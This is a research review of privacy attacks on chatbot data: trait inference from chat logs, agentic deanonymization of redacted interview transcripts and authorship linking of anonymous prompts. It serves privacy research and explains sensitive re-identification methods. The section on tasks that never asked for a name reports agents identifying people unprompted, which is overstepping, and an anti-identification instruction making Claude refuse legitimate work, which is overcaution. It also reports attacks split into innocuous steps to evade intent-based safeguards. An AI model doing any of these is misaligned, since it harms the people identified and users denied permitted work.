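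Each step included all the messages from earlier steps, so Llama's guesses were not independent, and the rule inflated its scores by much less than if they had been. The gap between the two versions, a rough measure of the effect, was 0.33 for age, 0.14 for gender and 0.02 for country. Country probably changed so little because Llama tended to keep its answer once the messages had included Portuguese or a local currency. Guesses about age are less stable because the same person might seem 20 when asking about exams and 40 when asking about a mortgage.

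The first version also claimed that the model needed only the first 5% of a typical user's messages, or about 21 messages for the median donor. It defined "context needed" as the smallest share of the history at which the model guessed correctly. This measure is undefined for users the model never got right, and the reported averages must exclude them. The model failed at every step for 95 of the 359 women. Counting each of them at 100% would put the average for women above 26%, but the reported average is 14.5%.

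The 21-message figure measures how soon the model inferred traits correctly, counting only the users it eventually got right. It therefore doesn't show the share of all users whose traits the model could infer from 21 messages. An attacker who makes a guess from those messages also can't tell whether it is correct.

The same problem affects a comparison with search histories. Of the Indian donors, 212 also shared their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing, and answered questions about religion, education, income and voting. In the first version, ChatGPT logs gave the highest scores for age (0.87), education (0.87) and voting (0.59). YouTube searches gave the highest score for religion (0.92) and Google searches for income (0.69). YouTube and Google searches tied on gender (0.93).

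The comparison can't settle which source reveals more, because the stopping rule favours whichever source leads the model to change its answer most often. It still suggests that chat logs can support the kind of profiling that advertisers have long done with searches.

### Whom the model got wrong

Because of the stopping rule, the first version counts a user as a miss only if the model guessed wrong at all twenty points in that person's history. These misses are therefore good evidence of errors that more text does not fix. The user counts in the last column are approximate, except those for women and men.

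| Group | Users | Share the model got right at least once | Users it never got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 359 | 73% | 95 |
| Men | 698 | 99% | 9 |
| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 90% | 39 |
| Aged 25–34 | 424 | 90% | 42 |
| Aged 35–44 | 185 | 79% | 39 |
| Aged 45 and over | 59 | 36% | 38 |
| Brazil | 205 | 100% | 0 |
| India | 456 | 90% | 46 |
| Nigeria | 206 | 76% | 49 |
| Pakistan | 190 | 58% | 80 |

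Given twenty tries per user, Llama guessed "45 and over" at least once for about 21 of the 59 oldest users. Random guessing would probably have done so for all 59. Llama seems to have had a strong prior that ChatGPT users are young, and a whole chat history often did not overcome it.

Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations to see how it justified its answers, and found four stereotypes:

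- Programming, networking or finance meant a man. The explanations for women whom the model took for men often called their field "male-dominated".
- Technical skill meant a Western education, and so an American or British user.
- Fluent English without local slang or currency meant someone in the US.
- Modern software, job hunting and short, informal messages meant someone young. The model placed some users over 45 who discussed 3D animation in the 25–34 bracket.

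The researchers acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer. The errors in the table are separate evidence, and they fit the stereotypes about gender and age well.

They fit the two about Western users less well. In the revised results, Llama missed about 140 Nigerian and Pakistani users but answered "US" or "UK" only 113 times, so some of the misses must have another cause. Llama probably missed some of them because it confused neighbouring countries. The first version's precision and recall figures imply that the model mistook about 45 Nigerian or Pakistani users for Indians.

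Inferring age and gender from stereotypes causes two different harms. A young man who writes code fits the stereotypes, so the model infers his age and gender correctly and he loses some privacy. A woman who writes code may keep her gender hidden, but anyone who relies on the model's guess will treat her as a man.

Zaman and Garimella argue that these harms fall mostly on people whom Western privacy law was not designed to protect. That may be true, but the study can't confirm this because it had no American or European users for comparison. The average scores hide some of the harm. The first version scored 0.84 for age even though the model never recognised most of the users over 45.

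### What gave the users away

Zaman and Garimella conclude that style and topic are enough to reveal these traits. Their evidence doesn't support such a specific claim, because the text also contained other clues, including the language people wrote in and facts that the filter did not remove.

Language is the most obvious clue to country. In this sample, someone who writes in Portuguese is almost certainly Brazilian. If every Brazilian and nobody else wrote in Portuguese, a rule that guessed "Brazil" for Portuguese writers and "India" for everyone else would have a weighted F1 of about 0.49. That is close to XGBoost's 0.52 and nearly twice the 0.26 for always guessing India, so it is a fairer baseline. Llama's 0.86 is still far higher, so the model must also be fairly good at telling Indians, Nigerians and Pakistanis apart.

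Language can reveal gender too. In Portuguese, women thank someone with "obrigada" and men with "obrigado", and many Hindi and Urdu verb forms change with the speaker's gender. A filter that looks for statements like "I am a man" would probably miss these forms, although they indicate gender almost as clearly.

Facts left after redaction include currencies and the names of exams. Someone preparing for the JEE, the entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, is almost certainly Indian. The first version of the paper states that direct markers like these "account for most of the correct predictions", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that style and topic were enough.

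The revised paper also does not make clear whether the text that Llama read still contained the names of people and places. Its methods section describes the NER software as a tool for the disclosure audit only, but other passages imply that the software also cleaned the text for the inference test. Zaman and Hoque write that software replaced names, locations and phone numbers with placeholders as soon as the donations arrived. If so, Llama would mostly have seen a placeholder where a user wrote "Lahore". Otherwise, it could often have read the answer directly, and the study would provide little evidence about redacted text.

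Even if the software did clean the text, it missed some personal information. Zaman and Hoque had Llama check the same users' conversations for health information and found some in 21% of them. They rated a small share as high-risk because of stigmatised conditions, direct identifiers or precise locations.

Topic and style are harder to separate from each other. Marta's question about explaining night shifts to her twins suggests a parent who is probably between 25 and 45, however she words it. That is a clue from topic. Style covers her spelling, punctuation, sentence length and habits such as starting with "Hi". Researchers could measure each of the four sources with a fairly simple experiment:

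1. **Language.** Translate every message into English and repeat the attack. The fall in the score shows how much the attacker relied on the choice of language, including gendered grammar.
2. **Leftover facts.** Replace currencies, exams, institutions and local products with neutral words, then compare the scores before and after.
3. **Topic.** Give the attacker only a list of subjects, such as "error in Python code" or "letter to landlord", and none of the user's own words.
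4. **Style.** Ask people from every group to write the same set of requests in the same language, so that topics and facts are constant and only the manner of writing differs.

The third experiment needs some care, because a label like "JEE preparation" would reintroduce a leftover fact. The first three experiments could use the histories the researchers already have, but the fourth would need new volunteers.

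The answers would affect which defence to choose. If the inferences rely mostly on personal facts left after redaction, a better filter might be enough. Paraphrasing could remove much of a person's style but would hide little of the topic, since a reworded note to a landlord is still about renting a home. The study does show that messages can pass a filter for explicit self-description and still reveal a user's country and, less reliably, gender.

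### Guesses about personality

Two groups of researchers have tried the same kind of inference on more intimate matters than age, gender and country. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users. According to Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, these users lived in the US and the UK and took a standard personality test. The test measures the "Big Five" traits: agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability, extraversion and openness.

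The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to sort users into three classes on each trait. Desmarais reports that accuracy was at most 61% and improved with longer histories. The model was most accurate on agreeableness and emotional stability and did poorly on conscientiousness.

The model inferred more from some kinds of chat than others. Its accuracy on extraversion was 44% above the baseline, in relative terms, for conversations about relationships and personal reflection. If the baseline were 40%, for example, accuracy would be about 58%. Cögendez and colleagues found better-than-random accuracy in several cases but not all.

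Earlier work also suggests such guesses are weak for any one person. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) compared GPT-4's estimates with users' personality test scores. The average correlation was 0.44 when the chatbot tried to draw out relevant information and 0.22 in a more natural chat. An ordinary assistant did markedly worse. A correlation of 0.22 means the estimates account for about 5% of the variation between people.

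In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) gave three models 555 interviews about people's recent emotional and social experiences. They too concluded that the models had limited ability to infer personality.

Guesses that are often wrong can still be useful to someone who makes millions of them. An advertiser or propagandist gains if a message reaches slightly more of the right people. Desmarais reports that the ETH Zurich researchers similarly consider the risk to individuals quite small but see major risks at large scale, such as manipulation campaigns.

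### Guesses from a conversation about mental health

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, asked how much one conversation reveals about a user. To avoid collecting real people's clinical details, they generated 240 conversations from profiles in a large US health survey. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played a user with a given profile, and GPT-5.4 played the chatbot. The researchers told Claude to write briefly and casually and to treat personal information as private by default. The conversations averaged about twelve user messages each.

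GPT-5.4 then read each conversation and tried to infer 21 attributes, such as age, occupation, marital status and history of counselling, giving up to three ranked guesses for each. On average, it found enough evidence to guess nine attributes per conversation, and its first guess was right for 76.5% of them. That comes to about seven correct attributes per conversation, or 8.5 if any of the three guesses counts.

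In the worst case, the model got 11 attributes right on its first guess and 15 within three guesses. The resulting profile describes a 43-year-old married woman with a master's degree, a child at home and a clinical job in a hospital, who has anxiety and depression and had counselling within the past year. A colleague who read this profile might recognise her, even though it doesn't include her name.

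The scores based on three guesses should be read with some caution because some attributes have very few possible values. The distress rating has only three levels, so three different guesses are certain to include the right one. The first guess at this rating was right 65% of the time. Whether someone is currently in counselling has only two possible answers. Wang and colleagues report that 239 of the 240 conversations exposed at least one sensitive mental health attribute, but this is much less surprising given that they count an attribute as exposed if any of three guesses is right.

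The researchers compared their synthetic conversations with transcripts of real counselling sessions. The model found evidence for about nine attributes in both, but the mix was different. It guessed the person's sex in 86% of the real sessions and 25% of the synthetic ones, and their age in 88% and 47%. Claude's characters talked about their depression but seldom mentioned the everyday details that real people let slip. The study therefore probably overstates how much such conversations reveal about mental health and understates how much they reveal about age and sex, though people may talk differently to a chatbot than to a counsellor.

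Wang and colleagues describe no redaction step, and users had openly stated some of the attributes the model got right. The study therefore doesn't show how much the model could still infer after redaction. But a tool like OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which targets names, numbers and addresses, would remove few of those statements.

### What the researchers recommend instead

Zaman and Garimella ended the first version of their paper by naming three alternatives to message-level redaction: output-side differential privacy, rewriting messages to disguise their style, and redaction that considers all of a user's messages together. They described these methods as harder to use, more damaging to the data and rarely deployed. They tested none of them, so their results show a weakness in message-level redaction but not whether any alternative would work better.

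The revised version puts more weight on controlled access and data-use agreements. A custodian would give chat logs only to approved researchers, who would agree to limits on how they use the logs. They might agree, for example, not to infer traits that users had not stated.

An agreement does not make the inference harder. Someone with access to the logs can still run Llama on them, and the custodian may never find out. But the agreement lets the custodian hold that person responsible, much as the protective order in New York makes the publishers' lawyers accountable. It offers no protection against the company that collected the conversations, which already has them all and may want to sell advertising.

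## Identifying a person from the facts left in a transcript

An attacker who guesses that a chatbot user is a British woman in her thirties still has millions of candidates. To name her, the attacker needs facts that few other people share and a public record that connects those facts to a name.

Suppose Marta asks a chatbot for help with a talk:

> I'm a hospital pharmacist. I spent three years getting our wards off paper prescriptions, and now I work nights. How should I open?

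An NER tool might mask "three years" as a date but would probably leave everything else. The message would still contain a role, a project and some career history, and perhaps only one person fits all three.

### How ordinary facts add up

To estimate how many people fit a description, start with a population and multiply by the share who match each fact:

matches = population × share for fact 1 × share for fact 2 × …

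This simple version assumes the facts are independent, meaning that one fact about a person doesn't change the odds of the others. The table shows the calculation for Marta's message with invented numbers, first under this assumption and then with one link between the facts.

| Fact | Share, assuming independence | People left | Share, with the link | People left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital pharmacist | – | 12,000 | – | 12,000 |
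| Led a switch from paper prescriptions | 1 in 100 | 120 | 1 in 100 | 120 |
| Spent three years on one project | 1 in 10 | 12 | 1 in 2 | 60 |
| Now works nights | 1 in 12 | 1 | 1 in 12 | 5 |

The simple estimate assumes that 1 in 10 pharmacists spends three years on a single project. But switching from paper is slow, and in this example half of the people who led a switch spent three years on it, which leaves five candidates instead of one. The simple method can also make the count too high. If project leaders are mostly senior, and only 1 in 60 of them works nights, the count drops back to one.

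Language models also make the mistake of treating related facts as independent. *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation* (Zheng, Das et al., 2025) describes a model that estimated how many people matched a post by an autistic woman with social anxiety. The model used the general rate of social anxiety, 10%, instead of the rate among autistic people, which is about 50%, so its estimate was too low by a factor of five. In the method the paper proposes, a model first works out which facts depend on each other. For 73% of texts, this method's estimate was within a factor of five of the figure human annotators had calculated.

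Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, apply a simplified version to real chatbot queries and warn that assuming independence often makes the count too low. They find this acceptable because it errs on the side of caution. It does so for someone deciding what to share, but not for someone whom an attacker wrongly names, because a count that is too low makes a one-in-five guess look like a certainty.

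Even a correct finding that only one person fits the facts doesn't reveal that person's name. Zheng and colleagues point out that a friend who knows the facts could recognise the writer, but a stranger usually couldn't, because public databases seldom record such facts. A stranger could find Marta if, for example, a conference programme listed her talk.

### From a description to a name

Lermen and colleagues divide the work of identifying someone into four stages:

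1. **Extraction.** A language model condenses everything a person wrote into a short description that covers job, places, interests and so on.
2. **Search.** The attacker looks for people with similar descriptions, either on the open web or in a fixed set of profiles.
3. **Comparison.** A model checks the best candidates against the description and rejects those that conflict with it. In Marta's case it would drop a doctor who had led a similar project.
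4. **Confidence filtering.** The attacker keeps only the matches that the model rates as most certain, and makes no guess about anyone else.

They tested this on people whose accounts they could already connect. In one test, they removed names and links from about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, then searched those accounts for the people in 987 LinkedIn profiles. At 99% precision, search alone found 4.4% of the people. Adding the comparison stage, in which a model weighs up the candidates, raised this to 45.1%. The method earlier used to re-identify Netflix subscribers, adapted for this test, found 0.1%.

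The paper's headline figure, a recall of up to 68% at 90% precision, fits two of its results. The attack found 68.3% of the LinkedIn users when choosing from 1,000 forum accounts, but about 55% when choosing from all 89,000. It also matched 67.3% of Reddit users from among 10,000 candidates, after the researchers had split each user's comment history into an earlier and a later half with a year between them.

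Both results are for people who had written a lot and who each had a match in the pool. When the attacker could use only what Reddit users had said about films, recall fell to 8.5%. It was 3.1% for users with a single film in common between their two sets of posts and 48% for those with ten or more. Identification therefore depends heavily on how much a person discloses, and people disclose a lot in long chat histories.

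### The scientists in Anthropic's interviews

The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts allow a more realistic test, because Anthropic had partly redacted them and the interviewees had no public account to match. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) started with the 125 interviews with scientists. A model picked out 24 that mentioned published work, and an agent with web search looked for the publications. The agent rated seven matches as very likely. Li checked all seven by hand and accepted six. The seventh interviewee's paper had probably not been published yet, though the agent had found earlier papers apparently by the same team.

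Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Finding the paper doesn't always show which of its authors gave the interview, but some of the matches were theses, which have only one author.

Being identified could do the interviewees considerable harm. Some doubted their own technical skills or criticised colleagues, and some described uses of AI that might break a journal's or an employer's rules. Anthropic told Li that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But in the script for its interviews with the general workforce, Anthropic assured people that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them.

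Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists, chosen because they had talked about their past research. It named 11 people. The researchers judged nine of the names correct and found that the transcripts contradicted the other two. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, identified six scientists in the same data but can't tell whether they are the same six that Li found.

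*AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) covers all 1,250 interviews in the collection, most of them with people in ordinary jobs. The table shows how much the choice of denominator matters.

| Study | Interviews in the set | Interviews attacked | Accepted matches | Share of those attacked | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 125 | 24 | 6 | 25% | 4.8% |
| Lermen and colleagues | 125 | 33 | 9 | 27% | 7.2% |
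| Wen and Li | 1,250 | 1,250 | 43 | 3.4% | 3.4% |

The 25% and 27% apply only to scientists who described their research, often research with a public paper behind it, so they are not rates for scientists in general, let alone for chatbot users. The 4.8% and 7.2% are minimums if the accepted matches are right, because interviews that the agent never tried to identify are counted as safe.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the matches are right, so Wen and Li repeated the attack up to four times and accepted a name only if it came up in at least three runs, at least two of them with high confidence. The direct attack produced 72 names for this check, and 42 passed. The model had first given nearly all of the other 30 with high confidence. The 43rd match came from an indirect version of the attack. Repetition removes lucky guesses, but not mistakes the model makes consistently.

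### Search histories and chat logs

Ko and colleagues tested whether an agent could name people from the AOL searches without clues like Thelma Arnold's surname. They removed histories in which people seemed to have searched for themselves, then chose 40 of the rest that had repeated searches about the same places, jobs or unusual interests. A Gemini agent with web access proposed names, and the researchers found public evidence supporting ten of them. The 40 histories were unusually promising for identification, and they still contained place names that a redaction tool would mask.

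The same researchers also tested the agent on actual ChatGPT logs. From 1,916 of their own group's sessions, they had a model select 30 conversations that seemed relevant to privacy, and they masked names, email addresses and file paths. The agent read the 30 conversations together and named one person correctly. It narrowed the field by location and affiliation, then by role and research topic, then by publications, and finally matched events in the chats to a public career history.

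The researchers could confirm this name because at most 12 people had written the logs. They identified one person from 30 conversations, but the share of writers identified is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 12 wrote those conversations. The data in this test most closely resembles a released chat log, but the test is also the smallest of the group, and the person identified again had publications.

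### Interviews with known answers

To measure success properly, Wen and Li needed transcripts whose subjects' identities they knew. They built a benchmark, AgentDoxx, from 822 real people who had hosted question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. A model collected facts from those pages. GPT-5.4-mini then wrote a fictional interview with each person about using AI at work, hinting at identifying details instead of stating them. Reviewers removed all personal names and details such as the titles of the subject's own works.

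The researchers prompted 15 model configurations, some of which were the same model with different settings, to identify the interviewee. Those with web access could make up to ten searches, and the researchers blocked results from the Reddit forum.

The best five configurations identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the subjects. A model could list several candidates and succeeded if the right name was among them. An attacker would still have to choose one, and the models' confidence ratings help with this. For the six strongest configurations with search, between 18% and 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with between 89% and 97% of the names the models rated as high or very high confidence.

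One objection is that these people are unusually easy to find. They had all publicised themselves online, and more than half were journalists, filmmakers, company founders or chief executives, professors or actors. Wen and Li accept that their results are not an estimate for the population.

Having a lot of public information about a person isn't enough by itself to identify them, though. On average, the models found 51% of the professors with high confidence but only 6% of the actors. Wen and Li suggest that a professor's institution, field and papers together point to one person, while a whole cast shares the same film credits. This may be part of the reason, but the invented interviews also included only a quarter of the facts collected about actors, compared with 44% for journalists.

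Ordinary people may also have a larger public footprint than they think. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen et al., 2026), agents used public sources to answer intrusive questions about consenting volunteers, and matched professional investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost. One agent worked out a home address from the letters and digits in a family's email domain. But these agents started from a known person, so the study shows how much an attacker can check once they have a candidate, but it doesn't show whether an anonymous transcript would lead to that candidate.

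The other objection is that a model wrote the interviews. When 30 people judged a mix of real and invented ones, they were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. The invented interviews therefore sound real, but they may still reveal more than real ones do. Wen and Li instructed the model to include as many of the facts as it naturally could, and just over half appeared in the interviews. Real interviewees aren't trying to do this. The 3.4% match rate in the real interviews suggests that the difference could be large, although the researchers used a cheaper model and a stricter test there.

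### What models already know

An agent can sometimes identify a person without searching the web. When Wen and Li turned web search off, three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, still identified between 15% and 28% of the subjects. The models had apparently learned enough about these people in training to recognise them from a description.

Search records show that a model sometimes searched for the right name before any result had mentioned it, which means it was checking a guess. When the researchers repeated those cases without search, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash still got about 80% of them right. In cases where the name had first appeared in the search results, they got only 25% and 18% right without search, respectively.

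Blocking web access or taking down the pages that a search finds would therefore not protect everyone. The people left unprotected are probably those who feature often in training data. Marta, who appears on a brass band's website and perhaps one conference programme, is more at risk from search. The hard part of identifying someone like her is finding the right page. In AgentDoxx, the models identified the person 91% of the time once the subject's name appeared anywhere in the search results, but even the best model got the name into its results for only 53% of the subjects.

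### What masking the names changed

Wen and Li then ran Presidio over 143 of the interviews and repeated the attack with 12 configurations. They report that 85.3% of the subjects were still identified by at least one attacker. A single attacker's average success rate fell from 75% to 62%.

The 85.3% figure applies only to a sample of interviews that at least one attacker had already solved, not to all 822, so the starting rate was 100%. The figure may also be too low for the sample itself. Kimi K3 alone scored 85.3%, so the combined figure for all 12 attackers could be the same only if no other attacker solved an interview that Kimi K3 missed, which seems unlikely.

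Presidio changed only 0.4% of the characters because reviewers had already removed the direct identifiers. The experiment shows that masking the remaining named entities gives little extra protection when the identifying facts are a job, a project and a period of time. It doesn't measure how much protection the first round of redaction gave. Masking the specific phrases that had helped earlier attackers worked better than masking named entities, as did several kinds of rewriting.

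### When the attacker names the wrong person

Every subject in AgentDoxx has a public page somewhere. In a real collection of chats, many of the writers won't, and an attacker may name somebody anyway. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect on precision:

precision = πR ÷ (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of writers who have a match. Among those writers, R is the share the attacker names correctly, and W is the share the attacker confuses with someone else. Among writers with no match, F is the share for whom the attacker still produces a name.

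Suppose an attacker names the right person for 45% of writers who have a match (R) and the wrong person for 2% of them (W), and also names someone for 2% of writers who have no match (F). If the writers of 10,000 transcripts all have a match, the attacker names 4,500 people correctly and 200 wrongly, for a precision of 96%. If only 1% of the writers have a match, the attacker names 45 people correctly and 200 wrongly (2 for writers with a match and 198 for writers without one). Precision falls to 18%, so about four in five of the people named did not write the transcript attributed to them.

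The high precision in AgentDoxx would therefore probably not carry over to ordinary chat logs. An attacker can compensate by raising the confidence required to accept a match. In a simulation with Reddit accounts where only one user in 10,000 had a match, Lermen and colleagues could still find about 9% of the users who had one, at 90% precision. But they knew the right answers and could use them to set the threshold. A real attacker would have to guess how many of the writers can be found.

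Wrong identifications also cause harm. In AgentDoxx, a model sometimes had the right name in its search results but gave another answer, and in 82% of those cases it named a specific wrong person. If this happened with a real interview, someone who had never spoken to Anthropic could be blamed for insulting a colleague or breaking a journal's rules. They would struggle to prove otherwise, because the real interviewee would have good reason to stay silent.

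### Tasks that never asked for a name

The attackers described so far all set out to identify people. Ko and colleagues also tested whether an agent might identify someone while doing ordinary office work. They generated pairs of small tables, one with customer or staff records and one with anonymous records. Exactly one person appeared in both tables. In one example, the user asks whether customers who write reviews also spend more, but never asks who wrote the reviews.

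Claude 4.5 linked the person to the anonymous record in 70% to 80% of such tasks, depending on the type of data. The rate was 25% to 50% for o4-mini and 0% to 25% for GPT-5. When the user openly asked for the person who appeared in both tables, GPT-5's rate rose to between 80% and 90%.

These rates probably overstate the risk in a real office. Each table had only ten records, and the tasks required the agent to combine the two tables, so matching records was nearly part of the job. The researchers also wrote the conversations to draw out a guess about identity. Still, the result is a problem for any safeguard that depends on spotting bad intentions, and an attacker can exploit this. Wen and Li split their attack on the real Anthropic interviews into steps that never mentioned identification, and this version alone found 27 of the 43 matches.

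Telling the agent not to identify anyone reduced Claude 4.5's identification rate in the ordinary tasks from 77% to 7%, and lowered its task-completion score only from 0.97 to 0.92. When the user asked for a particular customer, however, the same instruction lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.45, because Claude also refused legitimate parts of the work.

In AgentDoxx, a similar instruction cut the average success rate on the 143 sampled interviews from 75% to 22%, but it worked better on the models' answers than on their searches. Gemini 3.1 Pro no longer identified any of the subjects in its answers, yet their names still appeared in its search results for 62% of the interviews. Anyone with access to those search records could read the names. An attacker who runs a downloadable model can also leave the instruction out.

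## Linking conversations to an author by style and recurring topics

An attacker who already has some of a person's writing may be able to recognise more of it without biographical facts or a public record. Suppose Marta stops signing in to her chatbot and uses it anonymously, but the company still has two years of her old messages. Her new messages may contain no name or unusual fact, yet resemble the old ones because she writes "pls" for "please" or keeps asking about brass bands.

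Authorship attribution means deciding who wrote a text by comparing it with known writing by candidate authors. Researchers have mostly tested it on news stories, reviews and blog posts, which are typically several hundred words long. Chatbot conversations are much shorter, so until recently it was unclear whether the same methods would work on them.

### How software compares two texts

One old and simple method uses character n-grams, which are overlapping strings of n characters. With n set to 4, the message "rota pls" contains five of them: "rota", "ota_", "ta_p", "a_pl" and "_pls", where the underscore stands for a space. The software lists the n-grams in each text and measures how much two lists overlap. If no n-gram occurs twice in the same text, a common measure called cosine similarity is

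similarity = shared n-grams ÷ √(n-grams in text A × n-grams in text B)

The similarity score is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. Suppose someone at the hospital sends "rota pls" anonymously, and the company has one earlier message from Marta and one from her manager, Paul.

| Known user | Earlier message | N-grams in it | Shared with "rota pls" | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
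| Marta | recipe pls | 7 | "_pls" | 0.17 |
| Paul | please fix the rota | 16 | "rota" | 0.11 |

Nearest-neighbour matching assigns the anonymous text to the author of the most similar known text, who in this example is Marta. Real systems compare thousands of n-grams and give less weight to those everybody uses.

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Google's Gemini Embedding 2, for example, can turn a conversation into 3,072 numbers. Developers train general-purpose embeddings to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings, so an embedding would probably place "rota pls" closer to Paul's message about the rota. The same nearest-neighbour rule would then give Paul as the author. Developers can also train style embeddings, often on pairs of texts by the same author.

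The software matched Marta by a spelling habit and Paul by a topic he keeps writing about. N-grams can pick up both style and topic, as Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) note in *STEB*, a benchmark for style embeddings. A correct match therefore doesn't show which of the two the software recognised.

### Accounts, outsiders and unnamed clusters

In closed-set attribution, the true author is certain to be one of the candidates, so the software only has to pick the best match. In open-set attribution, the author may be someone else, so the software must also determine when to reject every candidate. Anonymous chats are nearly always an open-set problem because some of the people who write them never had an account. Closed-set scores are usually much better, but they are of little use for estimating how often an attacker would attribute an outsider's chat to one of the candidates.

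An attacker can also link two anonymous conversations to the same author without knowing who that is. This reveals less than the author's name would, but it can still do harm, as it would with Marta's messages about her landlord, her twins and her band.

### Matching anonymous prompts to registered users

Some companies sell anonymous access to chatbots by forwarding customers' prompts to a provider such as OpenAI without their names or IP addresses. The provider still sees the prompts. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils et al., 2026) introduced a benchmark, PromptAnonBench, to test whether the provider could match those prompts to its registered users.

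The benchmark draws on WildChat and on SWE-Chat, a collection of conversations between software developers and AI coding agents. The curators of both datasets had already filtered out the personal details they detected. Pham and colleagues also removed file paths, web addresses, usernames and project names from SWE-Chat.

| | SWE-Chat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 146 | 25,357 |
| Conversations | 3,989 | 172,509 |
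| Average conversations per user | 27 | 7 |
| Median words per conversation | 58 | 45 |
| What counts as one user | A username on the code-sharing site GitHub, or else a project name | A hashed IP address plus the browser's type and language settings |

The WildChat rule wrongly splits a person who changes phone or network into two users. If the attack correctly links the two, the benchmark counts the link as an error. Pham and colleagues therefore expect these splits to lower the measured success rate.

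The most recent quarter of the conversations was treated as anonymous. The attacker could use some or all of the earlier three-quarters, with the users' identities attached. This split simulates all users switching to an anonymous service on the same day. It also makes the attack harder than a random split would, because people's interests change over time.

The attack computes an embedding of each anonymous conversation, finds the nearest known one and accepts the match if it is confident enough. Pham and colleagues report two rates, both counted per user:

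- **Detection rate:** the share of known users with at least one anonymous conversation that the attack matched to the right account.
- **False-acceptance rate:** the share of outsiders with at least one conversation that the attack matched to any account.

When the known data ran right up to the switch, attacks using Gemini embeddings detected about 50% to 75% of the SWE-Chat users at a false-acceptance rate of 10% or less, compared with at most 5% for random guessing. On WildChat, they detected up to about 10% of users at the same false-acceptance rate, compared with at most 1% for guessing.

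The SWE-Chat figure is based on only about 30 known users, so it represents roughly 15 to 22 people, and each person changes it by about three points. The WildChat figure is much lower and is based on between 500 and 1,500 known users, depending on which period the attacker had data for. It is the better guide to general chatbot use.

Both figures count a user as detected if the attack found even one of their conversations. That is a reasonable way to measure harm, since a single link can attach a name to a sensitive conversation. But it gives heavy users more chances to be detected, and it doesn't measure the share of conversations the attacker can link.

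The attack was weaker with older data, though still much better than guessing. More data did not reliably help, because a longer history brings in more candidate users. Character n-grams did worse than embeddings on SWE-Chat. On WildChat, Pham and colleagues combined n-grams with a trained classifier, and this combination matched or slightly beat embeddings at low false-acceptance rates. Re-ranking the best matches with a language model did not improve the results in early experiments.

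Pham and colleagues also tested whether an attacker with no known accounts could group anonymous conversations by author. They scored the groups with a measure called BCubed. Suppose an attacker puts three of Marta's four conversations in a group with one of Paul's. For each of those three, precision is 3/4, because three of the four conversations in the group are hers, and recall is also 3/4, because the group contains three of her four. BCubed averages precision and recall over all conversations, then combines the two averages as F1 does.

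The best groupings scored about 0.45 to 0.6 on SWE-Chat and 0.4 to 0.5 on WildChat, while trivial methods scored 0.1 to 0.3. An attacker could therefore assemble profiles of anonymous users, but many would be incomplete or mix several people.

### How many of the matches would be right

With a detection rate of 10% and a false-acceptance rate of 10%, an attack wrongly links as many outsiders as it correctly links known users, provided the two groups are the same size. For example, if 1,000 registered users and 1,000 outsiders use an anonymous service, the attack correctly links 100 registered users and wrongly links 100 outsiders to somebody's account.

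| Known users | Outsiders | Detection rate | False-acceptance rate | Correctly linked | Outsiders wrongly linked | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 60% | 10% | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% | 10% | 100 | 900 | 10% |

The last column is a maximum because the attack can also match a registered user to the wrong account, an error neither rate includes. The 60% row shows the outcome if the SWE-Chat result held for 1,000 developers. It might not, because the attack would have to distinguish among far more candidates.

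As with the interview transcripts, precision depends heavily on how many of the writers have a match to find. A large provider may achieve high precision, since many people who try an anonymous service probably already have an ordinary account with the provider. Links that are right half the time might be good enough for an advertiser, but an employer who used them to discipline staff would punish many innocent people.

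### Whether the software recognises a style or a project

A developer who spends months on one app will keep mentioning the same functions, libraries and bugs. These recurring topics would link their conversations even if they wrote each one in a completely different style. SWE-Chat exaggerates this effect because Pham and colleagues used the project name as the identity when no username was available. In those cases, matching a conversation to its author only means matching it to its project.

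Two other results also point to topic. Rewriting the prompts in a uniform style hardly reduced the detection rate, which suggests that the embeddings relied on something other than style. General-purpose embeddings are also poor at recognising style. Rivera Soto and colleagues tested 40 models, including Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which ranks near the top of a standard benchmark for general embeddings. It scored 35 out of 100 at finding other texts by the same author, while the best style embedding, LUAR-CRUD, scored 78. A general-purpose embedding that links conversations well therefore probably relies heavily on their subject matter.

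Style embeddings don't fully separate style from topic, because a network trained on pairs of texts by the same author can also learn that authors repeat their topics. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) describes this as the content-confound problem. LUAR-CRUD scored only 20 on a test of matching texts by style, in which half the tasks included a decoy on the same topic.

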